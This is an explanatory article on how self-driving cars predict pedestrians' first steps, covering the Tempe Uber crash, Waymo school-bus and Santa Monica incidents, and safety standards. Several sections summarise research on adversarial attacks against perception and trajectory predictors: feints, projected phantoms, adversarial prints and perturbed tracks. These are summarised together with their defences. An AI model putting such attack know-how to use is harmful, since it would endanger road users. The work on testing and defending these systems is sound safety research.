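Average accuracy won't reveal the loss of a rare cue. If one pedestrian in 500 shows the cue, losing it can lower accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. That is less than the standard error from sampling, which is 0.3 points for a model that is right 90% of the time in a test on 10,000 pedestrians. Only 20 pedestrians in that test would show the cue, so if retraining also corrects 50 other predictions, accuracy goes up and the company has good reason to release the new model.

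When a learned cue stops working, the failure may not be noticed quickly on the road. A car that loses an early warning brakes slightly later, so it will usually just stop a little closer to the pedestrian. Engineers can write a test for a cue they know about, but not for the ones they haven't found.

People can notice when a car fails to respond properly to a designed cue that everybody knows, such as the flashing red lights and stop arm on a school bus. The law in many places requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children, but Waymo cars passed such buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo recalled over 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software. In November 2026, the US road-safety regulator, the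 National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened a new inquiry because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

Human drivers don't reliably stop for school buses either. A Waymo car that passed one in Austin on 12 January 2026 was one of six vehicles to do so, the trucking magazine Land Line reports. But a bus driver or school district can count these failures because passing a bus's extended stop arm breaks a written rule, whereas nobody outside Waymo could count the times a car ignored a pedestrian's lean.

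### Tempe

A written rule did not prevent the best-known death involving a self-driving car. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system's design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

The software sorted each detected object into a class, such as vehicle, bicycle or pedestrian. It then predicted the object's path from the typical goal of that class and from the object's earlier positions. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk got no goal. The software could still predict that they would cross, using their measured speed, but only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its earlier positions. The NTSB reconstructed what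 happened from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
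| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors followed the pedestrian for more than five seconds, but the software kept starting over. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s² per second. From the speeds and distances in the NTSB report, we calculate that the car needed about 42 metres to stop within those limits, so it could have started braking as late as 2.3 seconds before the impact. The software recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before the impact, and Uber had set it to suppress braking for one second after that because the company was worried about false alarms. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

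Other safeguards failed along with the predictor. The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber's system switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, it avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

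A learned cue based on Herzberg's posture would have helped little here. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, so a predictor that ran only on pedestrians would not have run. It was also dark, and she became visible in the forward camera's video only about two seconds before the impact. Her continued movement across the road towards the car's lane was a simpler, familiar cue that was available much earlier.

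The investigators could name the rules that had failed, so Uber could change them. It made the software keep an object's earlier positions when the object's class changed. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that its new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. An engineer can't correct a learned cue this directly without first identifying it. However, the rules were also readable before the crash, and Uber's cars had already driven that route about 50,000 times.

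### Santa Monica

In the Santa Monica collision of January 2026, hardly any of the pedestrian's body cues were visible to the approaching Waymo car. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last of five cars queuing near her school, walked to the front of it and crossed quickly through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Suburban stood between her and the Waymo car until she was already moving, so any preparation for her first step was out of sight. She reported minor injuries.

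Waymo compares its car's impact speed of under 6 mph with the roughly 14 mph its own model predicts for a fully attentive human driver. At 7 m/s², the car would have braked from 17 mph for about 0.7 seconds before impact, and the modeled human would have started braking about 0.3 seconds later than the car, which is a plausible difference in reaction time. But the comparison starts both drivers at 17 mph, and a careful person might have been driving more slowly past a line of cars dropping off children.

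If the car had begun braking equally hard at the same spot from 15 mph, it would have stopped before it reached her. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes more distance ($17^2 - 6^2 = 253$) than stopping from 15 mph ($15^2 = 225$). The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. The useful cues were the school, the time of day and the queue of cars, which a driver can respond to before any child appears.

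NHTSA is also investigating whether the car was cautious enough given the school and the children nearby. Its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the investigation on 28 January, describes the SUV as double-parked, but the NTSB's later account places it in a queue at a stop sign. We know of no finding from NHTSA since then, and the NTSB's preliminary account gives no probable cause. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that this was the second contact between a Waymo car and a child in federal records. Two contacts are far too few to tell whether the cars are worse at predicting children's movements than adults'.

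NHTSA has asked Waymo for the paths that the car had predicted for nearby road users, synchronised with the video, and for documents on how Waymo's cars detect and classify children. This evidence would help, but the answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

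## Can people trigger or hide a learned cue on purpose?

Someone could try to mislead the car in several ways, though nobody in Tempe or Santa Monica was trying to. A *feint* is a movement that looks like the start of a step into the road, made by someone who doesn't intend to take it. A *lookalike* is an object or image that the software mistakes for a person about to cross or for some other reason to stop. An *altered input* is a small change to the data that shifts the prediction in the wrong direction.

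| Route | What the attacker must know | What the attacker must control | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feint | That the car yields | Their own body | Public roads, though most of these people really did block the car |
| Lookalike | What the software confuses with what | Clothing, a print or a projector | A driver-assistance system and a simulator |
| Altered input | How the model, or a similar one, responds to many trial inputs | The data itself, or their own movement in fine detail | Recorded data and simulators |

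### Playing chicken with a cautious car

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) used this kind of game theory to analyse how pedestrians deal with self-driving cars. The payoffs below are our own illustration, given in seconds with the pedestrian's first. A collision counts as a loss of a million seconds.

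| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | 0, −5 | −1,000,000, −1,000,000 |
| Pedestrian waits | −10, −5 | −10, 0 |

Two outcomes are stable, meaning that neither side gains by changing only its own choice. Either the pedestrian steps out and the car yields, or she waits and the car keeps going. In this example, she steps out only if she thinks the probability $p$ that the car keeps going is below 1 in 100,000.

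Some human drivers are drunk or distracted, so $p$ is usually higher than that and she waits. Millard-Ball's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) argues that pedestrians will know an automated car is never drunk or distracted and follows the law, so they can cross safely whenever it has room to brake. *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians*, in Maclean's, gives liability as a reason for manufacturers to build cars this cautious.

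If the car also brakes for a lean at the kerb, the pedestrian gets a third option:

| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian feigns a step | 0, −5 | −10, 0 |

She leans, and steps out only once the car has slowed. If it keeps going, she is still on the kerb and has lost only the ten seconds she would have spent waiting anyway. In this example, a feint is never worse than waiting, whatever the value of $p$. The earlier a car responds to signs of a step, the less a pedestrian loses by testing it. If many people feinted, the lean would become a worse predictor.

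In *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018) turned the game into a series of moves in which both sides choose to go slow or fast. In the solution, each side becomes more likely to yield as they get closer, but always keeps a small chance of not yielding. If the car were certain to yield, pedestrians could push in front of it every time.

In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026), 27 people each crossed the path of a real vehicle 20 times. For safety, the vehicle could go no faster than 0.2 m/s, and participants had to take small steps so that they slowed by a similar ratio. When the two were on course to collide, the pedestrian went first 57% of the time.

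The game fitted participants' behaviour best when it treated a collision as only as bad as a 3-second delay, a far smaller penalty than anyone would assign to being hit by a real car. Participants may have been avoiding an uncomfortably close vehicle rather than an injury. If so, a car might discourage people without threatening to hit them, but an experiment at 0.2 m/s can't establish that.

A human operator on board made three emergency stops, all for participants who said they had deliberately tested the operator and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. Millard-Ball's game-theoretic argument predicts this behaviour, but it happened in only 3 of about 540 crossings. *Driver Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings* put 32 pairs of drivers and pedestrians in linked simulators and found that their behaviour varied widely and did not match the standard game-theoretic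 solution.

### What people do to robotaxis

In September 2026, a video showed a man hiding behind a pole and then jumping into the street in front of a Tesla Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. Carscoops' *PSA* (2026) reports that he tried it several times and the car stopped every time. A Jeep stuck behind it had to change lanes. People have done this for years. Herger (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab Challenged by Idiot*, recalls that the founder of Cruise, another robotaxi company, had a series of such videos.

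Other people block cars to reach the passengers. Griffith's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* describes how a man in San Francisco punched the windows of a Waymo car for about six minutes in January 2026. Waymo told the passengers it would not direct the car away while someone stood nearby. Police and company officials quoted in Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026) say a man there trapped Waymo cars and threw eggs at them. Futurism's *Horrifying Video Shows Fedora-Wearing Creep Trapping Woman in Robotaxi to Harass Her* reports that Waymo called such events "exceedingly rare" among its 100,000 weekly trips in 2024.

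These people mostly stood in the car's path, where any manufacturer would want it to stop, rather than exploiting a prediction. The closest case to a feint is the man's last attempt with the Cybercab, when the car stopped even though he did not step into the street. But he had just been running alongside it and jumping in front of it, so we can't tell from one clip why it stopped.

One test suggests that stepping into a crosswalk and then pausing often fails to stop a Waymo car. Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist for *The Washington Post*, repeatedly took one step into a marked crosswalk in San Francisco and waited. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that more than a dozen Waymo cars drove past him. Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?* quotes Waymo's explanation that its cars consider signs of intent such as forward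 motion. Fowler replied that California law requires cars to stop for anyone in a crosswalk. The test doesn't show how the cars would respond to someone who kept leaning forward.

Waymo's cars have also become somewhat more assertive, though they remain very cautious near crosswalks, according to SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026). In the game, greater assertiveness makes stepping out less attractive because pedestrians are less sure the car will yield.

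False alarms can injure people inside the car. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* cites at least 24 injuries to Waymo and Zoox test drivers in 2024 and 2025 from sudden braking or swerving. The article doesn't link any of them to a feint, but a pedestrian who feints in front of a fast-moving car could cause the same kind of braking.

### Phantom pedestrians and printed shirts

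In 2020, Ben Nassi and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University reported that a Tesla with driver assistance switched on slowed down for an image of a person projected onto the road. This is weak evidence about predicting a first step, because the figure was already in the road, and it is no evidence about current robotaxis with lidar.

*Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether printed clothing could stop a simulated car. The print looked like a flower to people but contained a pattern meant to make the software detect a stop sign. The attack targeted sign detection rather than crossing prediction, but the study is useful because it measured both what the software detected and what the car did.

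| Pedestrians beside the road | Runs in which the car stopped for a supposed stop sign |
|---|---|
| One, with the altered print, standing or walking | 0 of 10 each |
| Two, altered print, standing | 0 of 10 |
| Two, altered print, walking | 5 of 10 |
| Two, ordinary flower print, walking | 3 of 10 |
| Two, plain shirts, walking | 1 of 10 |

With one standing pedestrian, the software reported a stop sign an average of 18 times per run, compared with 10 for a plain shirt, but the car never stopped. An error in one frame often disappears before it can affect the brakes. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues attribute the successes to the walking pedestrians, who stayed in view longer.

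With only ten runs per condition, a gap as large as the one between 5 stops and 1 would arise by chance about 14% of the time, by our calculation using Fisher's exact test. The ordinary flower also did nearly as well as the altered one, so much of the effect may come from a red shape that resembles a stop sign. The researchers had also chosen the one driving program out of 27 that reliably obeyed stop signs.

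### Small changes to a recorded path

Most research on altered inputs concerns vehicles. A trajectory predictor uses a road user's recent positions to forecast their movement over the next few seconds. *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) altered normal vehicle tracks to maximize the forecast error, which rose by more than 150% across three models and three datasets. *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) restricted the changes to movements that a real vehicle could make. The error still rose by more than 50%, and in simulation the attack could make a self-driving car leave the road or hit another vehicle.

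Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) assumed in *DTP-Attack* that the attacker can't see inside the model and learns only whether each attempt succeeded. The search starts with a large change to the input that fools the model, then shrinks that change step by step as long as the model stays fooled. Each row below covers 100 scenes.

| Model and dataset | Average error before | Average error after | Manoeuvre attacks that succeeded |
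|---|---|---|---|
| Grip++, nuScenes | 4.34 m | 8.27 m | 81% |
| Grip++, Apolloscape | 1.66 m | 4.68 m | 76% |
| Trajectron++, nuScenes | 3.84 m | 8.15 m | 78% |
| Trajectron++, Apolloscape | 1.00 m | 4.23 m | 80% |
| Trajectron++ with a map, nuScenes | 1.99 m | 4.05 m | 41% |

The last column comes from separate attacks that tried to make a vehicle seem about to turn, speed up or slow down. The errors after the attack partly reflect the researchers' own choices. They set a target error of 7.5 metres on nuScenes and 3.5 on Apolloscape, and the search looked for the smallest change that exceeded it. The size of that change is therefore more informative: 0.12 to 0.45 metres. (Li and colleagues call this a mean squared error but give it in metres. If the figures are squared, typical shifts were 0.35 to 0.67 metres.)

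A movement of half a metre is easy to overlook in a car whose lane is nearly 4 metres wide, but it is about eleven times the forward lean that precedes a pedestrian's first step from the kerb. These results therefore don't show that a barely visible movement would fool a crossing predictor.

Li and colleagues describe an attacker who drives the calculated pattern near the self-driving car, but they tested this attack only on recordings, where the search could try up to 1,000 versions of the same two or three seconds. A driver on a real road gets one attempt, without knowing exactly where everyone else will be.

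An attack can also hide a movement. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025) describes a road user who collides with the car while the model forecasts a path that would miss it. It also criticises earlier attacks for sometimes changing the manoeuvre. If the altered track shows a vehicle starting to turn, forecasting a turn is reasonable. Pedestrians have little reason to hide a step from a car that might hit them, although someone staging an accident might want to.

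### Small changes to a skeleton

Other researchers have attacked networks that recognise actions from the positions of a person's joints. *Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition* (2019) describes itself as the first such attack on a deep network. *Towards Understanding the Adversarial Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Action Recognition* (2020) kept bone lengths roughly constant, changed joint angles only slightly and limited the speed of movement. *Understanding the Robustness of Skeleton-based Action Recognition under Adversarial Attack* (2021) reports success against several kinds of network on three datasets, and tested whether human viewers notice the changes.

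The early attacks often left a jitter that a check for unnatural movement could detect. *Quality-Preserving Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition* (Shum, 2026) presents an attack that avoids this jitter and keeps the movement natural, and reports that it beat earlier methods on two datasets.

All of these networks classify an action that is already in the recording, whereas a crossing predictor estimates what will happen next. Crossing predictors that use pose could plausibly have the same weakness, but we know of no test of this on JAAD or PIE.

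An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on whether they can edit the joint positions directly. In the earlier example, shifting all 576 coordinates by 0.05 pixels, or 0.6 millimetres at a distance of 20 metres, flipped the prediction. Someone with access to the car's software could make that change, but they could probably also interfere with the brakes. A person on the pavement can't control every joint to within a millimetre, and the pose estimator's errors would hide such small movements.

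### Are undesigned cues easier to exploit?

Pedestrians would probably find learned cues harder to exploit than designed ones, even though nobody chose the learned cues with misuse in mind. Anyone can guess that a car responds to somebody who turns towards the road and starts walking. But a learned cue may be an unknown combination of lean, foot angle and head turn, and a pedestrian would have to discover that it matters before imitating it.

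People could experiment on passing cars to find a cue, but this would be slow. Suppose cars brake for 10% of people who stand normally at a kerb and for 20% of those in a particular posture. Someone would need about 200 encounters with each way of standing to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing 1,000 postures with normal standing would take about 200,000 encounters.

Someone with a copy of the model could have a computer run the same comparison quickly, without understanding the cue. The search by Li and colleagues used only yes-or-no answers, and in one example 24 queries reduced the change to the track by 87%. How easily someone can exploit a cue therefore seems to depend more on access to the model than on whether an engineer chose the cue.

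An attacker may be able to design an attack using only a similar model. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues developed their print on a different network from the one that drove the car. Crawford and colleagues found that ordinary attacks on one network often worked on its retrained copies, but those copies shared its design and training data, which an outsider would not have.

The company has better access to its model than any attacker, so it can run these searches first. With head direction, it could ask actors to feign the cue and count the false alarms, but it can't do that for a cue it hasn't identified.

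Some cues are harder to fake than others. Anyone can lean forward and straighten up again, but the later part of a first step is hard to imitate without stepping. Kwag and colleagues' participants could not stop the step when the light turned red too late. This difference applies whether a model learned the cue or a person designed it. We know of no study that compares how easily people can exploit learned and designed cues.

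### Defences and their costs

**Training on altered data.** Cao and colleagues report that training on attacked tracks made their attack less effective. Zhang and colleagues explored adding altered tracks to the training data and smoothing the tracks. Such training can remove weak but real cues, as Elimadi's experiments suggest, and smoothing can delay them, as in the earlier example of the new pose estimator.

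**Agreement between sensors.** A projected figure has no depth, so lidar should not detect a body there. Maps can help too: a car can check whether a stop sign belongs at that junction, and the attacks by Li and colleagues succeeded least often against the model with a map. But requiring agreement also discards real detections. Suppose a camera and a lidar each detect 95% of pedestrians and each raise a false alarm in 1% of empty scenes, independently of each other:

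| Rule | Pedestrians detected | False alarms in empty scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if both detect someone | 90.25% | 0.01% |
| Brake if either detects someone | 99.75% | 1.99% |

In Dolgov's account of the pedestrian behind the bus, only lidar detected the moving feet. A car that required the camera to detect them too would not have responded to them.

Software can check whether a movement is physically possible and reject a skeleton whose bones change length or whose joints move too fast. The limits have to be loose because pose estimates are noisy. If a person is standing still 20 metres away and a keypoint jumps by 3 pixels between frames, the joint appears to move at about 1.1 m/s. Strict limits could also reject real people, such as someone who is falling or using crutches. An attacker can stay within loose limits, and Shum's attack was designed to look natural. If a check fails, it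 would be safer to ignore the pose and keep tracking the person than to discard the detection.

A feint passes all of these checks, because a real person makes a possible movement and every sensor records it correctly.

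## What should a car be allowed to do on the strength of such a cue?

A car that detects a lean at the kerb has to respond before it can tell a real step from a feint. Let $p$ be the probability that the pedestrian steps into the road. Slowing for someone who stays on the kerb costs $C_{\text{false}}$, mostly in lost time, and failing to slow for someone who steps out costs $C_{\text{hit}}$. Slowing is the better choice when $p\,C_{\text{hit}}$ is larger than $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$, which is the same as

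$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{hit}}}.$$

If failing to slow is 50 times as bad as slowing needlessly, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%.

Most misses end harmlessly, because a car that misses the early sign can usually still brake once the pedestrian is moving. This is why the ratio can be as low as 50 even though a life is at stake. If one miss in 10,000 leads to a collision, and we count a collision as equal to 500,000 needless slowings, the average miss is as bad as 50 needless slowings.

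### An alarm that is usually wrong

Suppose that one pedestrian in 100 steps out, and that a cue appears in 80% of those who do and 5% of those who don't. These numbers are invented. Among 10,000 pedestrians, they give:

| | Step out | Stay | Share who step out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue present | 80 | 495 | 13.9% |
| Cue absent | 20 | 9,405 | 0.2% |

Only 14% of the alarms are right, but that is seven times the 2% threshold for slowing, so the car should slow for every alarm. If a needless slowing counts as 1 penalty point and a miss as 50, a car that never slows gets 5,000 points, a car that slows for everyone gets 9,900, and a car that follows the cue gets 1,495.

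Gentle slowing can also prevent a collision. In the earlier example of a pedestrian 17 metres ahead, a car that drove on at 50 km/h for a quarter of a second before braking hard hit her at 7 km/h. If the car slows at 2 m/s² during that quarter second and then brakes hard, it stops 0.8 metres short of her. When the alarm is false, a car that slows at this rate for a full second and then speeds up again loses about 0.14 seconds. On a street with 200 pedestrians, it would slow about a dozen times, ten of them needlessly. Passengers might find that tiresome, so a company could reasonably set $C_{\text{false}}$ higher.

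The car should slow only when the cue raises an alarm if a miss is between about 6 and 470 times as bad as a needless slowing. That range is wide, so the answer doesn't depend much on the exact ratio. Below the range, the car should ignore the alarm, and above it, the car should slow for every pedestrian, with or without the cue.

Whether the car should slow for the cue depends on the street. Where only one pedestrian in 1,000 steps out, only 1.6% of those who show the same cue do so, which is below the 2% threshold for slowing. If the model still outputs 14% there, the car will slow for people it should pass at normal speed, so the rule works only if the model's probabilities are calibrated for that street.

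### Hard braking

When a pedestrian steps out, braking hard protects them better than slowing gently, but a driver behind may not react in time, and people inside the car can get hurt. The next table adds hard braking to the example. The figures are again invented, and they measure harm in units of one needless gentle slowing. Slowing gently still prevents 50 units of harm when the pedestrian steps out.

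| | She steps out | She stays | Average cost after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 60 | 0 | 8.3 |
| Slow gently | 10 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Brake hard | 0 | 10 | 8.6 |

After an alarm that is right 14% of the time, braking hard is slightly worse than doing nothing. It becomes better than slowing gently only when the chance that the pedestrian will step out exceeds 47%. The table makes hard braking look better than it is, because it leaves out the risk of a rear-end collision when the pedestrian does step out.

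If the car checks behind it and the road is empty, needless hard braking might count as 3 units of harm instead of 10. The average harm from braking hard after an alarm then falls to 2.6, which is close to the figure for slowing gently but no lower. A cue of this quality therefore justifies slowing gently, but the car should wait for a further sign, such as a foot leaving the kerb, before it brakes hard.

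### Can a cue add caution without removing any?

A cautious company might let a learned cue slow the car down but never make it drive less carefully. If the cue turns out to be a shortcut, the car slows needlessly, but nobody gets hit because of it. This policy also removes the reason to hide a cue.

Using the cue only to make the car more cautious is harder than it sounds, because a single trained model doesn't separate the cue's cautious and reassuring effects. In the example, a model without the cue would give every pedestrian a 1% chance of stepping out. A model that has learned the cue gives 14% to people who show it and 0.2% to everyone else, so its estimate is lower for 94% of pedestrians. Deleting the cue from the model's input doesn't restore the 1% estimate, because the model treats a missing cue as a sign that the person won't step out.

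This does no harm at a threshold of 2%, because a car without the cue would have kept its speed anyway. If a miss is 200 times as bad as a needless slowing, the threshold falls to 0.5%. A car without the cue would then slow for everyone, while a car using it would drive past 9,425 people at full speed, 20 of whom would step out.

To enforce the policy, engineers need a second estimate that doesn't use the cue, and the car has to act on the higher of the two:

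$$p_{\text{act}} = \max\left(p_{\text{model}},\ p_{\text{check}}\right).$$

The protection has a price. Here is the total cost for 10,000 pedestrians when a miss costs 200:

| Share of steps that the cue catches | Car trusts the model alone | Car also uses the check |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4,495 | 9,900 |
| 53% | 9,895 | 9,900 |
| 20% | 16,495 | 9,900 |

As long as the cue works as it did in training, the check more than doubles the overall penalty, because the car keeps slowing for people it could safely have passed. The check reduces the penalty once the cue catches fewer than about 53% of steps into the road. A company that can measure the cue's performance on the streets where it operates might reasonably let its cars use the cue to be less cautious. Nobody can make that measurement for a cue that hasn't been identified, so we think the car should keep the check in that case.

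Engineers can build the check without knowing the cue, by withholding whole inputs from it. A predictor that receives only the pedestrian's position, her movement and a map can't use the angle of her foot. Some of the withheld information will still reach it, because her bounding box widens with each stride. If the check learns from the same recordings of human drivers, it may also learn the main model's speed shortcut.

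A fixed rule would need no training, but a strict one is impractical. Suppose the car must always be able to stop before it reaches anyone standing at the kerb. If it brakes at 7 m/s² after a quarter-second delay, it could travel at 37 km/h when the pedestrian is 10 metres ahead but only 14 km/h when she is 2 metres ahead, so it would have to pass everyone at the kerb very slowly. A usable rule has to accept some risk, and that requires an estimate of how likely people are to step out.

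Caution also adds up across cues. If a model has ten independent cues that are only allowed to make the car more cautious, and each one fires for 5% of the pedestrians who stay put, at least one fires for about 40% of them.

### Where a check could sit in the software

Waymo trains its driving model end to end. Dolgov told Cheeky Pint that the main argument for doing so is that information doesn't have to pass through a narrow interface in the middle. Learned cues depend on this, because if perception passes on only "pedestrian, 17 metres ahead", the planner gets no information about whether the pedestrian is leaning.

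Tesla also trains end to end, and Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its self-driving software, went further in 2025, arguing that engineers can't define a clean boundary between perception and planning. One of his examples was a group of birds that wanted to cross the road and another that was content to stay where it was. This difference is hard to capture in a list of labels, and a network trained end to end doesn't need such a list. The example is a demonstration, though, with no error rate.

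Dolgov agrees with much of this but considers it insufficient. In a research project called EMMA, Waymo trained an ordinary vision-language model to output a path instead of text. Dolgov said such a model drives well in normal conditions but is orders of magnitude short of what a driverless car needs. Waymo therefore adds structured representations of things engineers know are there, such as objects, roads, signs and speed limits. According to Dolgov, this makes simulation more efficient, helps Waymo specify good driving, and allows extra safety checks while the car is on the road.

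Those checks are the obvious place for a caution-only policy. A rule about pedestrians near the lane needs a list of pedestrians, which a structured system has but an end-to-end network, which maps pixels straight to a path, does not. To check such a network, engineers could add a separate pedestrian detector and compare its output with the path.

Dolgov did not say what Waymo's checks cover or how independent they are of the main model. He said Waymo combines camera, lidar and radar data into one estimate of the scene, rather than making a separate estimate from each sensor and comparing them. Combining the data helps with faint signals, such as the feet under the bus. But if a safety check relies on the combined estimate for its objects, it will also miss any pedestrian missing from that estimate.

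### Duties and averages

Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports that, over more than 220 million driverless miles, the company's cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers had in the same areas. These are the company's own figures, but a gap that large would be hard to explain away. If the cars are that safe on average, a critic has to explain why it matters which cues the cars use.

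Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on automated vehicle safety for about 30 years, thinks the average is much weaker evidence than Waymo suggests. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, he argues that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in each situation. A good record elsewhere doesn't excuse driving past a stopped school bus, just as years without an accident don't get a human driver out of a ticket. He also notes that earlier versions of the software drove most of the miles, so they provide little evidence about a failure that a new version introduced.

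He supports this with a comparison from Austin, where the school district recorded 24 violations by about 200 Waymo cars, or 12 per 100 cars. He puts the figure for human drivers at roughly 1%. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because robotaxis drive all day. Dolgov's figures of 4 million miles a week for 3,000 cars work out to about 69,000 miles a year per car, perhaps six times as much as a private car. Waymo's rate per mile would then be about twice the human one. Koopman's principle doesn't depend on this ratio, though, because the law forbids passing the bus no matter how often other people do it.

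Koopman had predicted that end-to-end learning would improve ordinary driving but make rare failures harder to fix. He speculates that a shift toward end-to-end learning caused the school bus failures. Waymo tried repeatedly to fix them without success, which is consistent with his prediction, but a badly specified rule could also explain it.

A learned cue must not override a car's legal duty. Fowler's crosswalk test shows how it might. Waymo's explanation suggests that its cars drove past him because he showed no forward motion. If so, the missing cue made the cars less cautious than California law requires, on Fowler's reading. An explicit rule to stop for people in a crosswalk would have stopped the cars whatever the model predicted from his posture.

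No such rule exists for a woman who leans forward on the pavement. In her case, Koopman's criterion depends on what a careful and competent driver would do, and people may disagree about that. He also proposes that if a car handles a situation badly, the company should remove that situation from the car's operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it is meant to drive, until it has a fix that works. This remedy applies well to visual cues. If engineers have tested a cue only in daylight, for example, the company could keep the cars off the streets at night or have them ignore the cue then.

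### What the safety standards require

Three industry standards are relevant to behaviour that nobody specified. None is law by itself, but a regulator or court may use them to judge whether a company took reasonable care.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm caused by cars in which nothing has broken, a subject it calls "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). For example, a predictor may misread a rucksack even when it and the camera are both working as designed. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers have to find the conditions that trigger a hazard, reduce the risk, and show by testing that the risk from scenarios they haven't thought of is acceptably low. If a predictor relies on a cue that fails for wheelchair users and the developer hasn't discovered this, the result is an unknown hazardous scenario.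 Once the developer discovers it, the scenario counts as known and the developer has to deal with it.

ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It extends the same thinking to training data, the ways a trained model can be inadequate, and monitoring after release. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO issues before there is full agreement on a standard.

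UL 4600, which Koopman helped to write and which first appeared in 2020, requires a safety case, a structured argument in which the developer backs each claim about safety with evidence. The standard also calls for indicators that would reveal a false claim. For example, a developer might claim that the car predicts crossings equally well for people with and without walking aids, and then count missed crossings in both groups. A growing gap would show that the claim is false, whichever cue was responsible.

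A developer with good evidence about how the car behaves could satisfy all three without naming any learned cue. That seems sensible to us as a minimum, since nobody can list every pattern in a large network. The weakness is that there is little evidence about how the car behaves when a cue is rare.

### The law in late 2026

New United Nations rules follow the same approach. On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonisation of Vehicle Regulations voted for two matching sets of requirements for fully automated vehicles (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). One set falls under a 1958 agreement in which countries accept each other's approvals, and the other under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China but has no mutual recognition.

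The first set, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. UN News (2026) expected it to take about a month to enter into force, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object.

Like UL 4600, the rules centre on a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, lists general duties such as responding to relevant objects and not causing a collision. Manufacturers must also run an audited safety management system and report safety-relevant events after release. The draft sets no numerical performance thresholds and prescribes no technology. An inspector could ask how a company knows that its predictor works for children, but Sidley's summary mentions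 no requirement for the company to disclose which cues the predictor uses.

The car has to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The UK's proposal for the accompanying guidance, *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would let manufacturers explain how they apply this standard, whether they compare the car with a model of a driver or assess its behaviour directly. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, describes a later version in which no single approach is considered better. That would largely leave the dispute between Koopman and Waymo to each approval authority.

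According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a document on AI in vehicles, a retrained model counts as a new version, which the manufacturer must validate and assess again before sending out the update. The tests can reveal that the new network has stopped using a cue, but only if they include people for whom the cue mattered.

National rules vary. China published a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. According to the same tracker, it applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. The European Union already has approval rules for fully automated vehicles and amended them in 2026. In its feedback on an earlier draft of the European rules, the European Transport Safety Council criticised the tests for concentrating on other vehicles and covering pedestrians and cyclists too thinly, which is a serious gap for crossing prediction.

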